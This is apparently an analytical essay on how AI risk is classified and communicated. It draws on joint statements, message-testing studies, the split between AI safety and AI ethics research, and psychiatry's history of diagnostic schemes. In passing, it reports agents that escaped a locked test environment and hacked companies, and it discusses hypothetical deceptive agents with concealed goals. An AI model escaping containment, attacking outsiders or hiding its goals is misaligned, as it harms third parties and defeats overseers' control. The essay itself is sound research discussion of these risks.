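| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Superintelligence, which is a technology | A ban, with conditions for lifting it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI research and the speed it might bring, which is a process | Tools for slowing AI development on purpose |

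The three statements name different threats, and some people signed more than one, which suggests that signatories did not need to share a concept of the threat. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2026 letter. None of the statements' main demands depends on a particular account of how AI would cause a disaster. The introduction to the 2025 statement comes closest to giving reasons, but it lists several: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and possibly extinction. People worried about unemployment could therefore sign it alongside people worried about a machine takeover.

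The signatories therefore probably shared a demand, and leaving the mechanism open made it easier to support. "Pacing the Frontier" went further by asking for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Its signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An employee who thought a slowdown would never be necessary could still sign.

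Signatures alone cannot settle the question, because people sign for many reasons. Events also helped the 2026 letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A better test would be to ask signatories how they expected the harm to come about. If most of them gave the same answer, the shared concept would deserve more of the credit.

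The wording of each statement also excluded some people. A person worried about Case D, where a small group takes over a government, has good reason to sign the 2025 statement, which mentions lost freedom. The 2023 statement fits her worry badly because a dictatorship leaves most people alive. Someone worried about Case A could sign the 2023 statement if he thought the group's pathogen might kill everyone, but the 2025 statement's ban on superintelligence would not stop a much weaker model from helping that group.

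The word "extinction" caused the same problem in surveys. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 sentence. Of those who disagreed, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some accepted that it might pose other risks. A YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 found 70 per cent agreement with the same wording, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40 per cent. These results show that agreement with one sentence can vary widely, but the populations and dates differ too much for the gaps to reveal anything about the wording itself.

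People whose main worry is different can also write their own statement. In July 2026, two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier", more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published one about the economic consequences of advanced AI. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes their warning of a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

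When people agree that AI is dangerous without specifying how it would cause harm, they postpone their disagreements about what to do. Suppose three people sign the 2023 statement on AI risk, one because of bioterrorism, one because of deceptive agents and one because of war between nuclear powers. If a minister asks them what to do first, the first will recommend restricting what models tell users about pathogens, the second will recommend testing models for hidden goals, and the third will recommend arms control. Signing the statement helped them get a meeting with the minister, which is valuable, but the statement doesn't help them choose among these measures.

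### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics say that when a single catastrophic concept catches on, it takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. Unlike the neglect argument, which concerned risks that a concept leads people to overlook, this criticism concerns well-known harms, such as biased software and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and wanted a serious discussion of actual risks, and critics in the *Washington Post*, who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe at the expense of many others.

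In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the charge about policy. They cite a 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction. They also cite a Californian bill on catastrophic harms from advanced models, which critics accused of steering the American debate towards speculative threats. The state's governor eventually rejected it. Both examples show that politicians encountered the idea, but not that it hindered other laws.

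Defenders reply that worries about AI usually reinforce one another, a view stated in the title of the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A voter who learns that companies cannot fully control their models may also become more willing to support regulating recruitment software. But newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, so worries could reinforce one another in people's minds and still compete for coverage and hearings.

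Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect people's views. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines, either all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks or all about its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

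Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The p-values are corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

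| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
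| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. They did not appear to distract people from immediate risks, since six of the seven changes in the ratings for those risks were increases. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate risks, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

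Participants in every group also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the claim that catastrophic headlines make ordinary people care less about present harms, at least immediately after reading them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, since participants saw five headlines once. It is also weaker evidence about funding decisions, because participants could give every risk a ten, whereas a government that funds one programme may have to cut another. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

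Evidence from institutions is mixed. The EU Code still includes fundamental rights, but the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026. The omission could be distraction or a sensible division of labour, depending on whether the bodies that took over these subjects have the money and influence to deal with them. Testing the charge of distraction properly would require following budgets, hearings and staff over several years.

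### Which messages move people

Even if talking about extinction doesn't harm other causes, it may be a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

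The jobs theme came first, and children also did very well. Weapons had modest success, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract calls it the weakest theme across all demographic groups, which is slightly too strong, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade. Existential risk could rank last and still persuade many people. A high ranking for jobs would also not show that the theme persuades many people. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unsuccessful line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which was neutral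 without it.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and lack of personal experience of an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. They advise starting with harms that people already recognise and using the resulting pressure to secure general measures, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that campaigns might stall at narrow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots.

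They compare this strategy with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together under the term "the environment". The comparison is useful because "the environment" names something people want to protect rather than a threat, so campaigners never had to show that smog and the loss of species had the same cause. A similar term for AI, such as "human control over important decisions", could bring people together without claiming that Cases A to E are one danger.

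Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that people find abstract dangers more convincing once something similar has happened. In dial tests, members of a focus group turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. In July 2026, conservative and liberal groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the Hugging Face hack instead, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to participants. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

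Engagious calls the effect sizable but reports neither its size nor the number of participants. The August script also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The incident may well have caused most of the change, but the tests cannot separate its effect from that of the other revisions.

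Engagious recommends a script that uses a story to connect a list of concerns. It moves from present problems, such as jobs and privacy, to the hack, and then to three future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. Cases A, D and B would all fit this script. In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for policies without first getting people to agree on the threat.

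### What the message tests leave open

None of these experiments compares "loss of control", "extinction", "misuse" and "disempowerment" as names for the danger. Hoes and Gilardi treated AI escaping human control and the resulting catastrophe as parts of one narrative. Trippenbach and colleagues tested weapons and existential risk, but the messages varied with the theme, so they did not isolate the effect of the name. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a test that randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a *WIRED* article. The texts differ in author, style and vividness as well as in the danger they describe, so any of these could explain a difference in reactions.

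Research on climate communication offers a better model for choosing terms for AI risk. In 2024, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared how Americans reacted to "climate change" and to alternatives such as "climate crisis", and the more alarming term did not make people more concerned. This may be partly because "climate change" was already familiar after decades of use. The result is a reason not to assume that a stronger term works better, but it doesn't show which of several less familiar phrases about AI would work best.

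In a similar AI experiment, all participants would read the same description of a danger, and only its name would vary. Some would read about "loss of control", others about "misuse" or "extinction", and another group would see a short list. To test the communication argument, researchers would have to contact participants a week later, ask what they remembered, have them explain the danger to someone else, and check whether that person understood it. They would also need to ask which policies participants supported, because a memorable phrase could lead people to demand the wrong remedy. For example, someone who remembers only "loss of control" might ask for an off switch, which would not help in Case D.

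### Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics

The dispute about distraction also divides researchers. People who call their subject AI safety tend to study the control of advanced systems, while people who call it AI ethics tend to study fairness, accountability and harms to particular groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which the two communities deal with their differences:

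- In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other, for example by calling its work a fantasy or a triviality.
- In disengagement, researchers avoid the disagreement and say that they would rather get on with technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they attend the same conferences but hold separate sessions, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment.
- In critical bridging, they state where they disagree and work together on problems that both need to solve.

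Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, but they see some use in confrontation because it can expose hidden assumptions and because companies may sometimes use compromise to justify weak rules. Coexistence is more comfortable, but researchers can neglect problems that belong to both fields, and those in one field may rediscover what those in the other already know.

To find out how much AI ethics and AI safety research share, the researchers collected 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. After exploring the vocabulary with software, the team drew up 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One team member then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories, first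 from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. A paper that received a category from the other field's list indicated a possible overlap.

Researchers have identified seven areas of risk that both AI ethics and AI safety study, including systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, poor data transparency, weak governance and malicious use. Other subjects are studied almost entirely by one field. Ethics researchers study automated decisions that people cannot challenge and the use of algorithms to manage workers. Safety researchers study self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents.

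Even where the fields share a problem, they may want different things from a solution. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. A bank customer who is denied a loan needs a reason she can understand and dispute. An engineer looking for a concealed goal in Case B needs a map of the model's internal workings, which would be useless to the customer. Both could still benefit from a method for checking whether an explanation is true.

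The study is more useful for finding where to look for cooperation than for measuring how much exists. One person did all the coding, using only titles and abstracts, and the two collections come from different kinds of sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar the abstracts were and found that the fields had grown closer over time, mostly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers. They warn that part of the recent change could come from AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

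Most of the shared problems Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern tools and conditions that researchers in both fields need, such as sound benchmarks. These problems are not evidence that biased software and deceptive agents are the same threat. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask whether a single framework could treat present bias and future loss of control as points on one continuum, in which some people gain power over others and humans lose agency. They leave the question open, and their proposal for joint work does not depend on the answer.

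Andrew Critch, who devised the decision tree with Russell, called in 2023 for more unification of concerns about AI. Unification can mean persuading people to take each other's worries seriously, which doesn't require a common theory. An expert on discrimination and an expert on deceptive agents could both support independent audits while disagreeing about which danger is greater. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would put both experts in one field, but they would still have to decide what the auditors should look for.

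### One dialogue with two names

Governments can also cooperate without agreeing on a name. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term.

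The two names show that the governments could agree to talk without using the same label in public. They do not show that China rejects concerns about superintelligence or that the United States cares about nothing else. China may have wanted a wider agenda, preferred an established term, or wanted to avoid endorsing an American phrase. The United States may have chosen its term for a domestic audience. The agenda, the officials each side sends and any commitments they make would be much better evidence of what each government sees as the danger.

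The name could still matter if officials use it to decide what they may discuss. In Case E, a fairly ordinary AI tool makes nuclear missiles easier to find. That clearly belongs in a dialogue about AI, but an official who wanted to avoid the subject could argue that it falls outside a dialogue about superintelligence.

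## Using different concepts for different tasks

Washington and Beijing could agree to talk without a shared name for the subject, but they would need shared categories to compare figures on AI incidents. Supporters of the third position hold that every classification should be judged in this way, by the job that people want it to do. Their argument has three premises:

1. People classify AI risks in order to do something, such as estimate a probability, write a safety test or persuade voters.
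2. Different jobs reward different features. Anyone adding up probabilities needs categories that do not overlap, whereas overlap does no harm in a checklist. A court needs to know who acted, and a voter needs something short enough to remember.
3. Some of these features conflict, so no scheme can do every job well.

If the premises are true, nobody can say which concept of AI risk is best without first saying what it is for.

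The third premise is the weakest. Even if each job has its own ideal scheme, a single scheme that was second best for every job might still be better than five specialised ones, because people would have to learn only one and could compare their results. The third position therefore depends on how much trouble using several schemes at once would cause.

### Separate lists and a mapping between them

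The main objection to separate schemes is that they stop people comparing risks. If a company reports on cybersecurity, a regulator on loss of control and a scientific survey on malfunctions, a reader cannot tell whether all three are describing the same incidents. A company could also leave the risks it handles badly off its list and tell critics that the list has a different purpose from theirs.

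Psychiatrists have had this problem. Surís, Holliday and North (2016) recount in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* that American institutions were using five official systems of diagnosis by the 1950s, including separate ones for the army, the navy and the prisons. Hospital statistics also suggested that New York and London had very different proportions of patients with schizophrenia and with manic-depressive illness. In 1970, researchers who interviewed patients, rated videotapes and examined case records found that the large differences came from inconsistent methods of diagnosis. Where a New York psychiatrist saw schizophrenia, a London colleague would often have called the same patient's illness manic-depressive.

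Supporters of the third position reply that a published mapping can show which categories in one scheme correspond to which in another. OpenAI's "cybersecurity" would match the EU Code's "cyber offence" closely, while the Code's "loss of control" would match only some of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls malfunctions.

But mapping names to each other would not have helped psychiatrists in New York and London, because both groups already used the word "schizophrenia". The researchers discovered the difference by applying one method to patients in both cities. A mapping between AI schemes therefore needs worked examples as well as names. If two organisations classified the same 20 incidents and published their answers, readers could see where the organisations used a word differently.

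Mappings between categories are also hard to use with probability estimates. Suppose respondents to one survey put the chance of malicious use causing a catastrophe at 20 per cent, and another survey divides malicious use into weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The mapping shows that the first category covers the other three, but not how to divide the 20 percentage points among them. Researchers could avoid this problem by collecting estimates for specific scenarios and then grouping them under either scheme.

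### Categories and axes in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have tried classifying mental disorders by categories, by several axes and by a single underlying factor. The rules of their main American handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), changed along with its purpose. The first edition, in 1952, was for population statistics and allowed only one diagnosis per patient. The second edition, in 1968, allowed more than one. In the 1970s, a group at Washington University in St. Louis wrote criteria for research, which needs groups of very similar patients. As many as a third of the group's cases fell into the criteria's category for undiagnosed illness. Researchers can leave such patients out of a study, but a hospital still has to treat them.

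This history supports the idea that good categories depend on the task, but clinicians, researchers and insurers all came to rely on the same manual, the DSM. Surís and colleagues think many of them now use it badly, because busy clinicians lack the time to check the criteria and researchers often substitute questionnaires. They still want people to use the DSM, because communication and research would suffer without a shared system.

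From 1980, the DSM also had axes. In the fourth edition (DSM-IV), a clinician recorded five things about each patient:

- Axis I: clinical disorders, such as depression
- Axis II: personality disorders and intellectual disability
- Axis III: general medical conditions
- Axis IV: social and environmental problems, such as homelessness
- Axis V: a score for how well the patient was functioning overall

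The American Psychiatric Association dropped the axes from the fifth edition (DSM-5) in 2013. According to Surís and colleagues, the boundary between psychiatric and medical diagnoses was unclear, clinicians and researchers used Axis IV inconsistently, and the Axis V score was not a valid enough measure. The questions about timing and intent in AI schemes have similar weaknesses, as the example of the agents that broke out of an evaluation showed.

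These were faults in particular axes, and they do not show that asking several questions is a mistake. Dropping all five also removed the only axis dedicated to a patient's social situation, according to *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria*. But adding questions has drawbacks too. *Global Assessment of Functioning (GAF)* discusses proposals to split the Axis V score into several scales, which would give clinicians more information but could take longer to learn and use and make the results harder to analyse. Adding an eighth dimension to Chin's seven would involve the same trade-off.

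### One factor behind every disorder

A DSM diagnosis is a yes-or-no category, but many patients qualify for several diagnoses at once, and their diagnoses change over the years. *One p-Factor for All?* gives these as reasons why researchers turned to dimensional models, which measure how much of something a person has. One such model, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), groups symptoms that tend to occur together into narrow dimensions and then into broader ones, including internalising problems (such as depression and anxiety), externalising problems (such as drug dependence) and thought disorders (such as psychosis). Despite their name, Chin's dimensions are more like the old DSM axes, because he took them from existing writing about risk instead of finding them in data, and each has only two or three possible answers.

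People who score highly on one of these broad dimensions also tend to score highly on the others. This led some researchers to propose a general factor of psychopathology, which they called p by analogy with g, the general factor in intelligence research. The proposal resembles the search for a single concept of AI risk because it suggests that very different disorders partly share an origin.

In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 2,066 twins from England and Wales, using their symptoms at age 18. Several methods of calculating p ranked the twins in much the same order. A family history of mental illness, childhood poverty, low childhood IQ and maltreatment were each about as strongly linked to one broad group of problems as to another. Poor self-control was a partial exception, with a stronger link to externalising problems.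 If different disorders mostly have the same risk factors, it makes sense to describe them with one dimension.

Critics doubt that p is a real cause. In *A Critical Evaluation of the P-Factor Literature*, Watts, Greene and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers have mistaken a good statistical fit for proof, that versions of p from different studies do not match well, and that researchers have come to treat a summary of symptoms as their cause. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, disputes the claim that versions of p do not match. He compared four groups of Swedish men, about 1.5 million in all, who reached conscription age in different decades. p was almost identical in each group, with similarity scores of 0.99 or more on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In other Swedish data, p helped to predict later suicidal thoughts,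 criminal convictions and overdoses even after researchers accounted for the narrower factors.

Pettersson's results are good evidence that p is a stable and useful summary, at least in Sweden, but they do not show what p is. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five rival theories: a tendency to negative emotions, impulsive reactions to emotions, disordered thinking, low cognitive ability, and general impairment. Pettersson cautions that the causes behind data of this kind are very hard to identify.

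There may also be a common cause outside the patient. *Reification of the P Factor Draws Attention Away From External Causes* (Olthof, Lichtwarck-Aschoff and Fried, 2024) gives the example of parents whose families have been poor for generations. They may worry about money, fear for their children's future and blame themselves for the opportunities they cannot give them. They would score highly on several kinds of symptom, mainly because of their circumstances. Olthof and colleagues object that researchers who treat p as an inner vulnerability overlook poverty and discrimination, which is the psychiatric version of the neglect argument. The twin study partly supports both sides, since genes accounted for about half of the variation in p and childhood poverty was among the risk factors.

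Something similar could happen with AI. Competition can lead companies to cut short their tests for deception and weaken their safeguards against misuse, and it can push institutions to replace staff with AI too quickly. This would make Cases A, B and C more likely at the same time. An analyst who noticed this might look for a dangerous property that all the AI systems shared, even though the common cause was competition. A summary could still be useful before anyone found the cause. A regulator could count warning signs at each company to decide which one to inspect first, though the inspectors would still have to find out what to fix.

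### Where the comparison with AI fails

Psychiatrists can argue about p, the proposed general factor in mental illness, because they have data on millions of patients. To calculate whether deceptive agents and AI-enabled coups tend to occur together, researchers would need many cases with and without each, and they have no catastrophes of either kind. They could study smaller incidents, but companies and journalists report some kinds more often than others, and failures that developers quickly contain may be a poor guide to failures they never contain. Expert ratings can't replace these data, because pessimistic experts may rate every risk higher than optimistic experts do, which would produce a general factor in the ratings even if the risks had nothing in common.

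Psychiatrists also know that one case is one patient, whereas a case of AI risk could be a model, a company or a country. Researchers can follow patients for decades, which is one of the standard ways to check a diagnosis, since people with the same illness should have a similar course and respond to similar treatments. Nobody can check a category of AI catastrophe this way before the first catastrophe, and some catastrophes would leave no survivors to check it afterwards.

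The comparison with psychiatry is therefore more useful for showing how classifications go wrong than for predicting whether AI risks have a common factor. If anything, classifications of AI risk call for more caution than psychiatric ones, because psychiatrists had far more evidence and still removed their diagnostic axes after 33 years.

### Layered schemes and second lists

A layered scheme tries to serve several purposes by placing a few axes under a short headline concept. The headline could be "human control over important decisions", and the axes could be who loses control, who or what gains it, how quickly this happens and whether people can get it back. A campaigner would use the headline, and a safety team would use the axes. The axes distinguish Case D, where citizens quickly lose control to a small group, from Case C, where they lose it over years and nobody in particular sets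 out to take it. But Case E fits the headline badly, so the scheme would also need a place for dangers outside the headline.

Another layered model follows AI from the laboratory into society. It ties misalignment to training, when a system acquires its goals; misuse to deployment, when people start to use it; and systemic risk to diffusion, when society comes to depend on it. Competition makes the risks worse at every stage. The model's main advantage is that it shows how one problem can remain after people have solved another. If developers train a system that does what its users want, they have prevented Case B but not Case A or D. If they also prevent misuse, Cases C and E can still happen.

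In practice, the risks don't always follow this order. Terrorists might cause a catastrophe with a fairly weak model long before anyone trains a system that could take over. Agents can also attack outsiders during testing, before deployment. Diffusion is also a very mixed category, covering the loss of human autonomy, automated wars that escalate before people can intervene, and the mistreatment of AI systems that might be conscious.

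A company can also keep more than one scheme. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They use "typology" for a scheme based on concepts and "taxonomy" for one based on data. Since there are no data on AI catastrophes, they recommend typologies for the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies for the sources of risk, such as dangerous capabilities. They also say a company should have several taxonomies for each source of risk and at least two complementary typologies, because any single typology will probably miss something important. It should review them regularly, for example every three or six months, whereas DSM-5 took 14 years to plan and prepare.

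A second typology helps more the more it differs from the first. If each misses 20 per cent of the serious risks, and their gaps are unrelated, the two together miss only 4 per cent. If the second copies most of its categories from the first, they may still miss nearly 20 per cent. Such overlap is a concern because the MIT repository and Critch and Russell's decision tree both build on Yampolskiy's scheme. A company would do better to pair a list of how disasters start with a list of what people could lose.

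The EU Code, published two years after Koessler and Schuett's advice, is broadly consistent with it. Companies start with four named threats and then search through five types of harm, so in effect they use two lists. The match is not exact, because both lists come from the Code and may share some gaps. Chin's combination of dimensions and step-by-step pathways also fits the advice, although he uses the two methods for different purposes.

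### Four tests for a scheme

If schemes are good or bad for a purpose, people need some way to find out what a given scheme is good for. Four tests would help:

1. **Do its members share a cause?** If they do, evidence about one member is also evidence about the others.
2. **Do they share a remedy?** To check, people can take a measure that works on one member and ask whether it would work on the rest.
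3. **Do independent coders agree?** Several people should classify the same cases without consulting one another.
4. **Does it have a procedure for finding what it omits?** An "other" category is not enough unless somebody has to search for things to put in it.

The coder test needs a measure that accounts for agreement by chance. Psychiatrists use kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the trials for DSM-5, kappa for major depression was only 0.28. If coders would agree on half of the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.28 means they actually agreed on 64 per cent. Surís and colleagues note that these trials used ordinary clinicians with checklists, not experts with standard interviews. People who classify AI incidents from short reports will probably work in conditions no better than these.

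A very broad concept can make raw agreement meaningless. If coders had to say whether each of the five cases was a "harm from AI", they might all say yes every time, and their perfect agreement would provide no information about the cases.

A scheme with axes can pass the fourth test by revealing empty combinations. Koessler and Schuett describe a table in which Google DeepMind researchers combined three sources of misalignment with two paths to catastrophe. They found published scenarios for four of the six combinations, so they knew to look next at the other two.

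The table below applies the tests to a unifying concept, loss of control, and to a multi-axis scheme, the MIT repository's questions about entity, intent and timing. For the multi-axis scheme, "members" means risks with the same combination of answers.

| Test | Loss of control | Entity, intent and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | No: Case B can come from flawed training, and Case C from systems that work well | Only loosely: in Cases A and D people intend harm, but for different reasons |
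| Shared remedy | In part: an off switch may stop the agent in Case B, but nobody in Case C could do the work without the systems | In part: identity checks on customers may help in Case A, but not in Case D if the plotters run the company |
| Agreement between coders | Unknown, and doubtful until someone specifies whose control counts | Unknown: one person coded each risk |
| Procedure for omissions | None in the concept itself | In part: rare combinations suggest where to look, but only within the three questions |

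Which test matters most depends on the task. A theory of how catastrophes happen has to pass the first test, and a funder looking for one remedy for several dangers needs a concept that passes the second. The third test matters most for a database of incidents, and the fourth for a company checklist. The concept of loss of control would do better on the first two tests if it covered only AI agents that resist correction, but it would then leave out Case C.

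Researchers could replace both "unknown" entries with fairly little effort by asking ten people to classify 50 real incidents under each scheme. Publishing the answers would also provide the worked examples needed to map between the two schemes.
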